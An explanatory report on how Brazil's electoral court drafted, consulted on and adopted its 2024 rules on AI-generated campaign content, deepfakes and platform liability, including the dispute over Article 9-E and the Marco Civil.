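# What technology platforms asked of Brazil's electoral court on its 2024 AI and deepfake campaign rules, and what followed

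## The electoral court and its draft rules of January 2024

The Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, or TSE), Brazil's highest electoral court, runs the country's elections, decides disputes about them, and writes the detailed rules that candidates, parties and internet companies must follow in each election year. In January 2024 it published draft rules on campaign advertising for that October's municipal elections, when voters in 5,568 municipalities would choose mayors and city councillors. The draft covered AI-generated images and sound, and placed duties on "application providers", the Brazilian legal term for companies that run online services such as social networks, search engines and messaging apps. After a public consultation, the court adopted the rules on 27 February 2024 as Resolution 23.732, which went further than the draft on both deepfakes and platform liability.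 The court applied the rules in the 2024 elections and later revised them for 2026.

### Why a court writes campaign rules

Congress passes Brazil's electoral statutes, chiefly the Elections Law of 1997, and the electoral court (TSE) issues detailed rules for applying them. Its power rests mainly on Article 105 of that law. Justice Cármen Lúcia, the rapporteur (the judge who drafts the rules and proposes a decision to the full court), quoted the article in her vote accompanying the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024). Until 5 March of an election year, the court may issue any instructions needed to carry out the law faithfully. It must first hear representatives of the political parties at a public hearing, and it must keep to a regulatory role, "without restricting rights or establishing sanctions" that differ from those in the law. Resolutions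 published after 5 March do not apply to the next election.

The January 2024 draft was a set of amendments to Resolution 23.610, which has contained the court's rules on campaign advertising since 2019. A 2016 resolution allows such amendments only on listed grounds, including new legislation, a change in case law, and improvements in good practice and election technology. Cármen Lúcia cited the whole list without specifying which ground covered AI in campaigns.

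The limit in Article 105 is hard to apply. A rule on where a label should appear in a video looks like detail, while a rule that makes a company pay damages where the statute would not looks like a new sanction, and many possible rules fall between the two. Observatorio Legislativo CELE's *Judicial activism or democratic safeguard?*, a commentary from a Latin American tracker of free-expression law, takes the strict view that the court's resolutions adapt general norms to particular elections and cannot make legislative innovations. The news site MundoCoop described the same limit more gently, saying that the justices try to adapt elections to a changing reality, but always within electoral law and the Constitution.

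By January 2024, it was too late for Congress to settle the matter by passing a law. The Brazilian Report (2024) explained that, under the Constitution, a new electoral law cannot take effect if Congress enacts it less than a year before the next election. For the October 2024 vote, that deadline had passed in October 2023. Bill 2630, a broader bill on online platforms, had been under discussion since 2020, but Congress had not passed it. The TSE could still set rules for the election, and it had until March to do so.

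The court's later deadline makes sense only if its resolutions don't change the substance of the law. Otherwise the one-year rule would protect candidates from late changes by Congress but not from even later ones by judges. So the more the AI rules went beyond existing statutes, the weaker the reason for letting a court write them in an election year.

### What platforms were liable for in early 2024

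The statute most at risk of a collision was the Marco Civil, Brazil's internet law of 2014. Under its Article 19, a platform was in general liable for what a user posted only if it had disobeyed a court order to take the post down. Article 57-F of the Elections Law carried the same model over to campaign advertising, according to Observatorio Legislativo CELE. (The Supreme Court changed the Article 19 rule in 2025, too late to matter for the 2024 elections.)

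Suppose a voter posts a doctored recording in which a candidate for mayor appears to admit taking bribes. The candidate reports it to the social network on Monday. The company may remove the recording under its own terms of use, but it is not liable to the candidate if it leaves the recording up. On Wednesday an electoral judge finds the post unlawful and gives the company the post's exact web address and one day to remove it. The company becomes liable for the voter's post only if it misses that deadline.

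The rule exists to keep companies from removing lawful posts for fear of liability. A platform that had to pay for every unlawful post it failed to remove after a complaint would be inclined to remove lawful ones too, since it loses much less from a wrongful removal. But the rule also delays the removal of unlawful posts. Official campaigning in Brazil starts in mid-August and the first round of voting is in early October, so a recording that stays up for three days circulates for a noticeable part of the campaign. If those are the last three days, a court order may have very little effect.

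### The draft, provision by provision

Most of the January wording appears in the left-hand column of the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Análise de Contribuições* (2024), a table that shows the text put out for consultation beside the proposed amendments. The wording below for Article 9-C and the first two paragraphs of Article 9-B comes from proposals in that table that copy the draft and change a phrase or two.

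Article 9-B began by requiring labels in campaign advertising of every kind. The requirement covered any content fabricated or manipulated, wholly or in part, by using digital technologies "to create, replace, omit, merge, alter the speed, or superimpose images or sounds". AI was only one of the technologies covered. The label had to state explicitly and prominently that the content was fabricated or manipulated, and had to name the technology used.

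This was very broad. Read literally, it applied to a campaign that sped up footage of a rally (altering speed) or laid a jingle over it (superimposing sound). It covered only images and sounds, so text from a chatbot fell outside it. The article's first paragraph defined fabrication or manipulation as creating or editing "synthetic content" beyond adjustments meant to improve the quality of image or sound. Brightening a dark clip was therefore exempt. Whether adding the jingle was exempt depended on the meaning of "synthetic content", which Article 9-B did not define. If it meant only AI output, the rule was narrow enough to be manageable. If it meant anything digitally edited, nearly every campaign video in the country would have needed a warning, and voters would probably soon have stopped reading the warnings.

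The article also did not specify who had to attach the label. It required that the advertising "must be accompanied by" the information, and a platform could reasonably worry that this duty applied to it too. For breaches, the draft cited Article 323 of the Electoral Code, whose first paragraph punishes people who make, offer or sell videos with untrue content about parties or candidates. Using an existing penalty was one way to respect the bar on new sanctions, but this one was a poor match because an unlabelled video can be truthful.

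The second paragraph banned campaigns from using fabricated or manipulated content conveying facts "known to be untrue or gravely decontextualised" if it had the potential to damage the balance of the contest or the integrity of the electoral process. The ban extended to boosted content, meaning posts or search results whose reach a campaign pays a platform to increase. Because the ban required both falsehood and potential harm, a labelled video in which a cloned voice read out a candidate's real programme would have been lawful. The court thus proposed in January to handle deepfakes mostly through disclosure, and banned them outright only in the final text.

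The draft also expanded Article 10, which already barred advertising designed to create artificial "mental, emotional or passionate states" in public opinion. The article would now cover the use of technological tools to fabricate or tamper with media intended to spread belief in a "false fact" about candidates or the election. This provision required neither potential harm nor knowledge that the fact was false, so the same doctored clip could comply with one article and violate the other. Other provisions referred to "disinformation", "unlawful content" and "fraudulent news", and a company writing instructions for its moderators would have had to guess whether the court meant the same thing by all these terms.

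The third paragraph of Article 9-B was probably the most consequential part of the draft for the platforms. It required the application provider responsible for circulating boosted content of the prohibited kind to take steps to investigate it and make it unavailable "after notification" that it was unlawful. The paragraph did not say who had to send the notification, which left two readings open. If it meant notice of a court order, the paragraph added little to Article 19 of the Marco Civil. If a complaint from a rival campaign was enough, it departed from Article 19 for paid content, and did so by resolution. The word "investigate" favours the second reading, because a company that receives a court order has nothing left to investigate. But the draft set no deadline and no penalty for ignoring a notification, which would be odd if it was meant to create a new form of liability.

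Article 9-C went beyond paid content. It would make any provider that allowed electoral content on its service responsible for adopting and publicising measures to "prevent or reduce" the circulation of unlawful content affecting the integrity of the electoral process. These had to include effective means of notification, access to a complaints channel, and corrective and preventive action. The duty would apply before anyone complained, whereas under Article 19 a platform has no obligation to act until a judge has ruled on a particular post. But again, Article 9-C did not make a company liable for a post that its measures failed to catch.

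The remaining duties concerned advertising, where the companies had money at stake. The Brazilian Report noted that Google and Facebook were the biggest recipients of campaign funds in the 2022 general election. Under the draft's Article 3-B, campaigns could boost political content before the official campaign period on the same terms as during it, provided they did not explicitly ask for votes and kept spending moderate and transparent. Providers that sold boosting had to maintain transparency tools showing the advertising, the amounts and the people responsible for payment. The draft did not specify whether the public could search these tools, how quickly providers had to update them or how long they had to keep the data. Read literally, the duty also covered non-political advertising.

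Amendments to Article 28 barred campaigns from paying for priority in search results to attack an opponent or to spread false data or gravely decontextualised information, even where the falsehood benefited the campaign that paid. They also barred campaigns from using the name of an opposing candidate or party as a keyword for paid search advertising, "even with the purpose of promoting positive advertising".

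Article 29 put two obligations on companies that sold boosting. First, they had to switch off all paid campaign advertising online from 48 hours before the election until 24 hours after it, even if the campaign had bought it earlier. A company can automate this once it knows which advertisements are electoral. Second, they could not sell boosting for content that conveyed a fact known to be untrue or gravely decontextualised and that affected electoral integrity. This was much harder, because to be certain of complying, a company would have to judge the truth of political advertisements before accepting payment for them.

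A smaller provision would require local electoral judges to follow the TSE's decisions on removing or keeping identical items of disinformation about the electoral process, and a judge who did not would face a complaint to the TSE. Another would let the court use the verdicts of fact-checking agencies that had cooperation agreements with it when deciding whether the duty of care in Article 9 had been breached.

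### The consultation

The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (2023) announced the consultation in its official gazette of 18 December 2023. It would post the drafts on 4 January, which met the minimum notice of fifteen days before the hearings, and an online form would stay open from that day until 23:59 on 19 January. Three hearings followed, each starting at nine in the morning:

| Date | Subjects |
|---|---|
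| 23 January 2024 | Opinion polls, auditing and inspection, electoral systems, general acts of the electoral process |
| 24 January 2024 | Candidate registration, the public campaign fund, campaign accounts |
| 25 January 2024 | Campaign advertising, complaints procedure, electoral offences |

The parties are the only group that Article 105 obliges the TSE to hear, but it invited everyone to comment. Parties, regional electoral courts, professional associations, companies and private citizens all had to use the same form by the same deadline. Campaign advertising was one of ten subjects under consultation, but O Jacaré's *Sugestões sobre regras para eleições municipais podem ser feitas até hoje* (2024) counted AI among the most sensitive matters, and described one aim as preventing the use of fabricated images and voices to attribute false statements to candidates and election officials.

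Only people who submitted a written suggestion could ask to speak at the hearings, and they asked on the same form. The court chose speakers by the relevance of their suggestions and the time available, and promised to publish the list of approved speakers on 22 January. Each speaker had five minutes, with no extension, in person or by video, and the court broadcast the sessions on YouTube. It expected each hearing to last about two hours, enough for some two dozen speakers. Five minutes is short for a company with objections to half a dozen articles, so any detailed argument about wording had to go in the form. A federal prosecutor was to attend every session, according to Band Amazonas' *Combate à violência política de gênero será prioridade nas Eleições 2024* (2024). The process produced 80 oral and 945 written contributions across all the draft resolutions, according to Observatorio Legislativo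 CELE.

The suggestions went to Cármen Lúcia, then the court's vice-president. Its president, Alexandre de Moraes, had appointed her to prepare the 2024 rules. A working group included staff from her office, the presidency and several technical departments. According to her account in the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral resolution, the technical departments examined the suggestions and sent her a report with an updated draft, which she used to prepare the text for the full court. She also considered proposals from the regional electoral courts, fellow justices and specialists in digital technology, so a change made between January and February may not have come from anyone who filled in the form.

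Speakers at the hearing appeared by name on a public broadcast, but the table that the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral published does not show who proposed each change. Its three columns give the draft text, the proposed change and the rapporteur's vote. The table also mostly omits the reasons for the proposals. Some entries contain only a note that the person had offered no wording and had merely repeated the justification. This suggests that the form asked for reasons separately and that the court left them out of the table.

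## What platforms and others asked for, and what the court accepted

### Who took part

The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's table of contributions contains no names, and accounts of the hearings are too general to show whether any particular technology company took part. The Brazilian Report (2024) described the third day, on campaign advertising and AI, as discussions between experts, NGOs and citizens. Band Amazonas listed private organisations among the participants at the first hearing, but that session dealt with subjects such as opinion polls and auditing.

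One proposal asks the court to respect "the freedom of business models" and the operational autonomy of application providers, which a company or trade group is much likelier to have written than a voter. Other proposals match almost word for word, probably because the submitters shared drafts. But people who wanted stricter rules did this too. Two demands for searchable public archives of political advertising differ only by a comma, so matching text suggests coordination but does little to show who was coordinating.

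Each entry carries the vote of the rapporteur, Justice Cármen Lúcia: accept, accept in part, or do not accept. An "accept" means less than one might expect. She accepted one version of the label rule that covered only AI output, and others that kept the draft's much broader coverage of digital editing. She also accepted a proposal for the courts to remove, on their own initiative, synthetic content that refers negatively to the electoral courts. Taken literally, that would cover an AI-made cartoon about a slow vote count. Her votes probably record agreement with an idea, or part of one, and not a promise to copy the text. She gave almost no reasons for them. (For the 2026 rules the court published contributors' reasons as well, and in TSE's *Contribuições SRE* the broadcasters' association ABERT identifies itself.)

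### Removal with or without a court order

Twenty proposals tried to settle who had to notify a company about prohibited boosted content, or to change what the company had to do next:

| What would trigger removal | Proposals | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or other judicial notice, in express terms | 8 | None accepted |
| Notice of a "decision", notice from the electoral courts, or formal notice from a "competent authority" | 3 | None accepted |
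| Notice under existing provisions that require a specific court order | 3 | None accepted |
| Any notification, with a deadline of 24 hours or two hours | 3 | None accepted |
| Any notification, with a 24-hour internal procedure and records of each step | 1 | Accepted in part |
| Any notification, with removal first and investigation afterwards | 1 | Accepted |
| Any notification, for all prohibited content and not only boosted content, with no investigation step | 1 | Accepted |

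Cármen Lúcia refused all fourteen proposals that would have made companies wait for a court or some other authority. Another request for "judicial notification" failed as part of a longer proposal. That proposal would also have banned every digital manipulation except improvements in image or sound quality, so its request for court orders was not meant to weaken the rules.

The fourteen proposals mostly support their requests by citing existing legal provisions. Several cite Article 38 of Resolution 23.610, which requires a removal order to give the exact web address of the content. Another cites Article 57-B of the Elections Law, which makes a company liable for boosted content only if it disobeys a specific court order. The implied argument is that Congress had already decided the question and the electoral court may not overrule it by resolution. This is a strong legal argument, and for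 paid content it is stronger than one based on the general rule in Article 19 of the Marco Civil, because Article 57-B deals with paid content directly.

Google and Meta had taken a similar position at a Supreme Court hearing in March 2023. Pontes (2023) reported that their lawyers opposed making platforms more liable, arguing that this would not guarantee a safer internet, and preferred to improve the industry's existing self-regulation. This makes it plausible that one or both companies asked the electoral court for a court-order rule in January 2024, but doesn't show that they did. Parties, lawyers and free-expression groups could have made the same request for their own reasons.

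The argument against waiting for a judge is that it takes too long. Yet the rapporteur also rejected the three proposals that only added a deadline, including one that would have given companies two hours to deal with AI content. She instead accepted a proposal that changed the order of the steps. Under the draft, a company would investigate a complaint about a paid video and take the video down if the complaint held up, whereas under the accepted proposal it would take the video down first and then investigate. If a campaign made a false complaint about a rival's lawful paid video on the Wednesday before a Sunday vote, the video could stay offline for the rest of the campaign, because paid advertising has to stop 48 hours before the vote.

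The other accepted proposal dropped the investigation. It also deleted the word "boosted", which may matter more because the duty would then apply to an ordinary voter's post. Article 19 was meant to leave decisions about that kind of content to a judge.

Requests for precise court orders did better in another part of the draft, on the duty of local judges to follow the TSE's decisions about identical disinformation. Cármen Lúcia partly accepted all four proposals that local removal orders meet the requirements of Article 38. But she also agreed to extend the duty from identical content to "substantially similar" content. A company can find exact copies automatically, but deciding whether a re-edited clip with a new caption is substantially similar takes judgement, and a web address in the order helps with that.

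### Labels and the deepfake ban

The changes to the labeling rules mostly suited the platforms. The first proposal in the table for Article 9-B was to replace the draft's "fabricated or manipulated" content with "synthetic multimedia content" generated by AI. Cármen Lúcia accepted it, and TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024) uses nearly the same phrase. A campaign that sped up footage of a rally with ordinary editing software would no longer need a warning. This helped campaigns at least as much as companies, so the request could easily have come from a party or a marketing consultant.

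The draft had also left open who must attach the label. The rapporteur accepted one proposal that the user supply the information, and another that limited the duty to candidates, parties and their alliances. She partly accepted each of five more proposals, on content published before the official campaign, which put the duty on the advertiser, the publisher, the user or the producer. She refused the idea that social networks should identify and mark manipulated posts themselves.

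This is probably the clearest gain for the platforms in the table. Detecting AI-generated audio and video at scale is difficult and error-prone, whereas displaying a label supplied by the campaign is easy. The weakness is that a campaign that wants to deceive voters has no reason to label its own fake. The rapporteur accepted three proposals for a legible notice at the start of the item and refused one that would have allowed a watermark or some other method of marking.

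Cármen Lúcia accepted a definition of synthetic content that was wider than the label rule she had accepted a few dozen pages earlier. It covered text as well as images and sound, and it included any significant modification by digital technology, of which AI was only one example.

The contributions also include the deepfake ban. Where the draft column was blank, someone proposed prohibiting campaign advertising that used tools to synthesise human images or sounds, "whatever its form or modality". The rapporteur accepted this and refused a competing proposal to allow deepfakes in campaigns with a prominent warning at the start. A middle option, which would have allowed the use of a person's image or voice with express authorisation, was partly accepted, but the court did not adopt it. According to TSE's *Instruções para as Eleições 2024* (2024), Cármen Lúcia's slides for the session of 27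 February, the ban applies even with the person's permission, and whether the deepfake helps or harms a candidacy.

The final ban therefore closely matches a public proposal. It is less certain that the ban came from that proposal, because the rapporteur also took advice outside the consultation. A total ban is simpler for a company's moderators in that they need not decide whether a clip is false or could distort the contest, though they still have to decide whether it is synthetic.

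The draft did not mention chatbots, but Cármen Lúcia also accepted a proposal to limit campaign chatbots and avatars to preprogrammed questions and answers, and to ban chatbots that use text from a large language model to stand in for a candidate. The slides describe a milder final rule, under which a campaign may use a chatbot but may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or another real person.

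### General duties and fact-checks

Article 9-C gave platforms a general duty to "prevent or reduce" the circulation of unlawful content. Two proposals would have required them instead to take "reasonable and proportionate" measures, within the technical limits of each service, to mitigate the risk from manifestly unlawful content. One of these was its proposer's second choice, after deleting the article. Cármen Lúcia rejected both, along with a request simply to delete the article and a version that asked only for "best efforts".

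A company can meet a duty to take reasonable measures even when harmful posts get through, but under a duty to prevent circulation, a judge could treat each of those posts as evidence of failure. The word "manifestly" would also have excused companies from acting on doubtful cases.

The court partially accepted a third "proportionate and reasonable" text, the one about freedom of business models. That text also listed reporting channels, corrective and preventive action, and publication of the company's measures. The draft already contained all of these, so partial acceptance does not necessarily mean that the court accepted any softening.

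One proposed narrowing of the platforms' duty reached the final rules. Two nearly identical proposals replaced "unlawful content" with facts "known to be untrue or gravely decontextualised", and the rapporteur accepted them in part. The February slides describe the duty in very similar terms. The smaller category benefits companies, but their moderators must now judge whether a claim is true.

Elsewhere she made the article stricter. She accepted a version that called the measures a "duty" and required companies to adapt their terms of use. She also accepted a proposal that companies report how many items they had acted on, which ones, and by what criteria. But she rejected the most demanding proposals, including biometric identification of every user and a requirement that companies block claims listed in a court database before they reached a large audience, or be liable for the disinformation.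 She also rejected a proposal to require campaigns to submit an assessment of their AI use at least 90 days before the electoral period.

The dispute over fact-checking ended better for the platforms. The draft did not restate whose "duty of care" judges could measure against fact-checkers' verdicts, so a platform had reason to worry that its opponents would cite a verdict as proof that it should have removed a post. Cármen Lúcia accepted a proposal to confine the provision to candidates, parties and their alliances, and the adopted text does so. She refused four requests to delete the provision and refused to exclude agencies that had held government contracts in the previous two years. She partly accepted a proposed requirement that agencies publish their methods and that the accused have a chance to respond.

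### Paid advertising

Companies had less success with rules on services they sold. Cármen Lúcia had let campaigns take over the duty to label, but she refused every attempt to move the main advertising duties from the seller to the buyer.

Six proposals would have removed the companies' obligation to switch off paid campaign advertising around election day or shifted it to the advertiser. Under one of these, the company would only have had to supply a scheduling tool. Seven more would have deleted the ban on selling boosting for false or gravely decontextualised content, or applied it to candidates, advertisers or citizens in general. She refused all thirteen proposals.

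Some of the thousands of small campaigns would forget to switch off their advertisements, so it makes sense to leave that job with the company. The objection to the ban on sales is much stronger. A campaign usually knows whether it has invented a claim about its opponent, while the company sees only the finished advertisement. A company with thousands of local races to monitor may find it cheaper to stop selling political advertising than to check it.

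Two TikTok employees, Barreto and Cereguin, explained in the slide presentation *Eleições 2024* that the service already barred parties, government representatives and candidates from advertising, and rejected any advertisement that referred to an election. Most of the disputes over boosting would therefore have mattered little to TikTok but a great deal to Google and Meta, so reading the table as a single industry position is risky.

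On transparency, the rapporteur accepted two proposals that limited the required tools to political and electoral content. She also accepted three demands for archives that anyone could search, showing in real time each advertisement's content, its cost, who had paid, and the profile of the audience. Another proposal she accepted added purchases of search keywords. The duty thus covered fewer advertisements in far more detail, and companies now have the problem of deciding which ones count as political.

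The most detailed proposal from people who wanted to study the advertising archives asked for access to advertisements that a company had since removed, the exact number of people who had seen each one, and a dedicated interface for systematic data collection. Cármen Lúcia accepted it in part. She refused proposals for companies to keep the data for three, four or seven years, so researchers had no assurance that it would remain available after the campaign.

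The court received six requests to delete all or part of the limits on search advertising and accepted none. A narrower alternative would have banned buying an opponent's name as a keyword only where the buyer meant to confuse voters or falsely attribute authorship. A little-known candidate for mayor could then have shown her own programme to people searching for the incumbent, which is hard to describe as deception. The rapporteur rejected this alternative too, and extended the ban to other terms that unmistakably identify an opponent, such as a well-known nickname. Both search companies and challengers who wanted to buy the keywords had an interest in deletion.

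The draft required specific consent before anyone used sensitive personal data, such as religion or health, to profile users for campaign advertising. Cármen Lúcia rejected all four proposals to allow the other legal grounds in Brazil's data protection law as well.

### What the companies told the Senate in June

Statements from named companies on AI and the election came later. On 12 June 2024, more than three months after the court adopted its rules, the Senate's Committee for the Defence of Democracy held a hearing on the subject. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), the official transcript, lists representatives of X, Google, Meta and TikTok on the panel. The committee gave each speaker ten minutes.

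Renato Monteiro, X's global head of privacy, spoke first. He told the senators that X acted on posts that broke its policies, whether or not they were made with AI. The company put visible labels on manipulated media when a reliable source reported a violation. Its policy on civic processes banned posts that misled people about when, where or how to vote. He also recommended Community Notes, a feature that lets users add context to one another's posts, and mentioned emergency channels for the authorities.

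He said briefly that any rules should reflect how platforms differ, including in how they rank and amplify content, and should balance safety with free expression and data protection. This resembles the January proposals about the technical limits of each service, but he was discussing AI regulation in general and did not mention the court's February resolution in his opening statement. His remarks are evidence of what X thought in June, but only weak evidence of what it might have asked for in January.

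Senator Teresa Leitão, a member of the committee, recalled that in the previous campaign someone had altered a recording to sound like her inviting people to an event for a candidate she opposed. She called it relatively simple but highly compromising. A label added voluntarily by whoever made the recording would not have helped her much. The court-order proposals that Cármen Lúcia had refused would have let a platform wait for a judge before taking the recording down.

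### The liability rule missing from the table

The most important rule for the platforms does not match any draft provision or proposal in the table. According to the February slides, companies are liable if, during the electoral period, they fail to immediately remove certain high-risk content and accounts, including antidemocratic acts and hate speech. The nearest proposal covered only boosted content. It would have made companies responsible, without the protection of the existing court-order rule, for boosted content that contained political violence or that was false or gravely decontextualised and affected electoral integrity. Cármen Lúcia rejected it, and the table lists it among proposals that were outside the draft's scope and lacked enough support to be included.

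In *Protegendo o oásis enquanto aprendemos a usá-lo*, a technical note for the Brazilian think tank Instituto Sivis, Zétola and Marsiglia (2024) named a lack of public debate in the drafting as one of the resolution's main weaknesses. This is too harsh on the process as a whole, since the court had opened every article of its draft to comment and changed many of them, but it is fair for the liability rule. Companies, or others on their behalf, had asked for protection from a duty to act on complaints about particular kinds of content. The draft they saw did not make them liable for failing to act before anyone complained.

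## The adopted resolution and the dispute over platform liability

The electoral court (TSE) adopted Resolution 23.732 on 27 February 2024 and published it on 4 March, a day before the legal deadline. According to the minutes in TSE's official gazette, *Diário da Justiça Eletrônico* (2024), the only dissent among the seven justices came from Floriano de Azevedo Marques, who voted against the ban on buying an opponent's name as a search advertising keyword. No justice dissented from Article 9-E, which makes platforms liable if they fail to remove certain content immediately and drew most of the later criticism.

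### Labels, chatbots and deepfakes

Article 9-B requires whoever is responsible for a campaign advertisement to disclose images or sound made with AI. The notice must be explicit, prominent and accessible, and must name the technology. The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral set a form for each medium:

| Medium | Form of the notice |
|---|---|
| Audio | At the start |
| Still images | A label (watermark), repeated in the audio description |
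| Video | At the start, plus the label and the audio description |
| Print | On every page or side that uses AI content |

The resolution requires no label for improvements to image or sound quality, or for logos and similar graphics. It also exempts customary campaign marketing, such as a montage that makes candidates and supporters appear to have posed for the same photograph. The montage exemption is strange, since such an image can suggest a meeting that never happened.

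Campaign chatbots and avatars must also carry the label, and they may not simulate a conversation with a real person. If a campaign breaks the label or chatbot rules, the platform must remove the content at once, on its own initiative or on a judge's order.

Article 9-C keeps the draft's ban on fabricated content that spreads damaging falsehoods, and adds a ban on deepfakes. The deepfake ban prohibits synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person in order to help or harm a candidacy, even with that person's permission. It does not cover still images, so a campaign may publish an AI-generated photograph of its candidate if the picture is labelled and does not spread a damaging falsehood.

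Read literally, the words "or fictitious" make Article 9-C prohibit much of what Article 9-B permits. Article 9-B allows labelled avatars, but an avatar that speaks on video is a synthetic fictitious person, and a campaign has little reason to make one except to favour its candidate.

The resolution treats a breach of Article 9-C as abuse of political power and misuse of the media, for which a candidate can lose registration or, after the election, office. A fine is still possible even if the clip is removed. The draft applied Article 323 of the Electoral Code, which covers untrue campaign content, to missing labels. The final text moves that reference to Article 9-C, where it fits false content but not truthful deepfakes.

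### What platforms must do

Article 9-D governs how platforms run their services, while Article 9-E sets out when they are liable for other people's posts. Much of the later argument depends on this distinction.

Article 9-D requires platforms to take measures against falsehoods that could affect electoral integrity. They must adopt suitable terms of use, improve their recommendation systems, publish the results of their actions and, in election years, assess the impact of their services on it. They may not sell boosting for such falsehoods. If a platform has boosted one, the court can order it to run a correction with the same reach, free of charge.

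Under the article, a platform that detects such content, or hears about it from a user, must immediately stop boosting and monetising it, make it unavailable, and then investigate the accounts involved. These duties do not depend on notice from a judge. The companies lost the argument over court orders, though only for content that could affect "the integrity of the electoral process". That phrase plainly covers a false claim that voting machines switch votes, but it may not cover a false claim that a candidate has a criminal record. Someone asked for a definition during the consultation, and the rapporteur refused, according to the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral table.

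Under Article 9-E, platforms are jointly liable, in civil and administrative law, if during the electoral period they do not immediately remove content and accounts in five "cases of risk":

- conduct, information and acts that amount to listed crimes against democratic institutions
- notoriously untrue or gravely decontextualised facts that affect the integrity of the electoral process, including voting and counting
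- grave and immediate threats of violence, or incitement to it, against electoral judges, prosecutors and staff or against court buildings
- hate speech, including racism, homophobia, and Nazi or fascist ideologies
- content fabricated or manipulated with digital technology that lacks the required label

Joint liability means a victim can claim the full damages from the platform without first pursuing the person who posted the content. The list does not include deepfakes as a separate category. A platform can be held liable for leaving up a deepfake that is unlabelled or spreads a falsehood about the election, but apparently not for leaving up a labelled deepfake of a candidate praising her own programme. If her campaign made that video, the candidate could still lose the office she had won.

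Article 9-F requires local judges to follow the full TSE's rulings on falsehoods about the voting system, the electoral process or the electoral courts when they handle identical or substantially similar content. The judges may give platforms less than 24 hours to comply with removal orders. Article 9-G creates a public archive of these TSE decisions, including refusals to remove content. The court can order platforms to supply the removed file, screenshots of the comments, IP addresses and engagement figures, but only the engagement figures become public.

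Article 27-A requires any company that sells boosting for political content to keep a real-time archive of the advertisements. Anyone must be able to search it by keyword or advertiser and see precise spending, the number of people reached and the targeting criteria. Researchers must also be able to collect the data systematically through a dedicated interface. The definition of political content is very broad and covers elections, parties, officeholders, government proposals, bills and the exercise of political rights, regardless of how the platform classifies the advertisement. Existing sellers had 60 days to comply, until early May 2024. The duty also applies in years without elections.

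### A cloned voice under the rules

A mayoral campaign might clone its opponent's voice, use it to fake a promise to close the town's only clinic, and pay a social network to promote the unlabeled clip.

The campaign has broken the label rule, and the deepfake ban would apply even with a label. The boosting is also unlawful because Article 28 now lets campaigns pay only to promote themselves, not to attack others. The candidate who benefits risks losing registration or office. The advertising archive should show who paid, how much, and whom the campaign targeted.

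The platform must remove the clip because it has no label. If it does not do so immediately, it is jointly liable under Article 9-E, which does not require a prior complaint. Its duties under Article 9-D are less certain, because a lie about a clinic may not affect the integrity of the electoral process. Article 9-F also does not help the victim much. It covers falsehoods about the election system, so a ruling against this clip would not automatically bind judges dealing with copies elsewhere.

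The same clip would have fared differently under the January draft:

| | January draft | Adopted resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Would a label make the cloned voice lawful? | Yes, unless the content was untrue and potentially damaging | No |
| What obliges the platform to act? | "Notification", from an unspecified source | The missing label |
| Does the removal duty cover unpaid posts? | No | Yes |
| Is the platform liable for leaving it up? | The draft did not provide for this | Yes, jointly with whoever is responsible for the clip |

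### Article 9-E and the consultation

The court's consultation draft did not include Article 9-E, as the numbering confirms. The draft's new articles on online content stopped at 9-C, and contributors who wanted to add provisions numbered theirs from 9-D.

An incorrect cross-reference in the adopted text also suggests that the liability rule was added late. Article 9-G requires judges to keep track of the archive of decisions to comply with Article 9-E, but the duty to follow those decisions is in Article 9-F. Without the liability article, the later articles would each move up one place and the reference would be correct.

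The rule may have come from inside the court. In her vote, which the TSE published in the gazette, Cármen Lúcia reported that she used 58 suggestions, partly accepted 96 and rejected 243. She counted proposals from fellow justices and digital specialists among the 96. Companies may have heard about the rule informally in February, but the consultation gave them no chance to object to it.

### The case against Article 9-E, and the replies

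Critics argue that Article 9-E contradicts the Marco Civil and that the court had no power to write it. At the time, Article 19 of the Marco Civil made platforms liable only for disobeying a court order, whereas Article 9-E makes them liable for not acting immediately. Costa makes this conflict the central thesis of *O uso da inteligência artificial na propaganda eleitoral brasileira*, an article in a journal on the website of Rio de Janeiro's regional electoral court.

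Poffo, Archegas and Furtado (2024), in *Desafios na regulação de Big Techs*, point out that Article 9-E does not specify the event from which "immediately" is measured, and suggest using the Marco Civil to fill the gap. "Immediately" would then mean immediately after a court order. This would remove the contradiction, but the article would add very little, since platforms were already liable for disobeying orders. It would also be inconsistent with Article 9-B, under which platforms are expected to remove unlabelled content on their own initiative. However, Article 9-D states that its duties need no judicial notice, while Article 9-E has no such statement, and a platform's lawyer could argue that the omission was deliberate. "Immediately" probably fits the resolution as a whole best if it is measured from when the platform detects the content or receives a complaint, but a company facing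 unlimited claims for damages would want that stated explicitly.

The objection to the court's power is separate from this question of timing. Poffo and colleagues argue that a resolution cannot override a statute, a point already implied by the requests for court orders. They add that the American Convention on Human Rights requires restrictions on expression to be set out clearly and precisely by law. Article 19 did allow for "legal provisions to the contrary", but critics can answer that a court resolution is not a law in that sense. The bar on new sanctions in Article 105 of the Elections Law also supports the objection.

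Poffo and colleagues also expect the article to give platforms more reason to remove lawful posts, because platforms must act immediately on content covered by terms the resolution does not define, such as "gravely decontextualised" and "hate speech". The researchers had no figures on how often platforms removed lawful posts.

The court replied briefly. The resolution cites Article 57-J of the Elections Law, which requires the TSE to regulate online campaigning in light of the technology available at each election. Cármen Lúcia's vote describes the platforms' obligations as indispensable to their "duty of care" and "social function", which she says the Constitution establishes for everyone. She does not discuss Article 19. *Integridade da Informação nas Eleições e Plataformas Digitais* (2026), a report from the Brazilian law school IDP, also treats the duty of care and social function as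 guiding principles for platforms in elections, and describes Article 9-D as regulation based on prevention.

Defenders also have a precedent in ADI 7261, in which the Supreme Court upheld the TSE's 2022 resolution on election disinformation. The Supreme Court held that the power of Congress had not been usurped by the TSE, which had long dealt with disinformation through rulings and regulations. It also saw no apparent conflict with the Marco Civil, since the 2022 rules concerned control over profiles, channels and accounts and did not suspend whole services.

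These replies are much more convincing for Article 9-D than for Article 9-E. A duty to run a complaints channel or assess risks can plausibly be described as detail about how online campaigning works. A rule on who pays damages is harder to describe that way, and the 2022 precedent did not concern joint liability for users' posts. Still, the precedent shows that the Supreme Court is willing to give the TSE considerable discretion, which may help explain why nobody had challenged Article 9-E there by the time Poffo and colleagues wrote in late 2024.

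### What Google and Meta argued about liability

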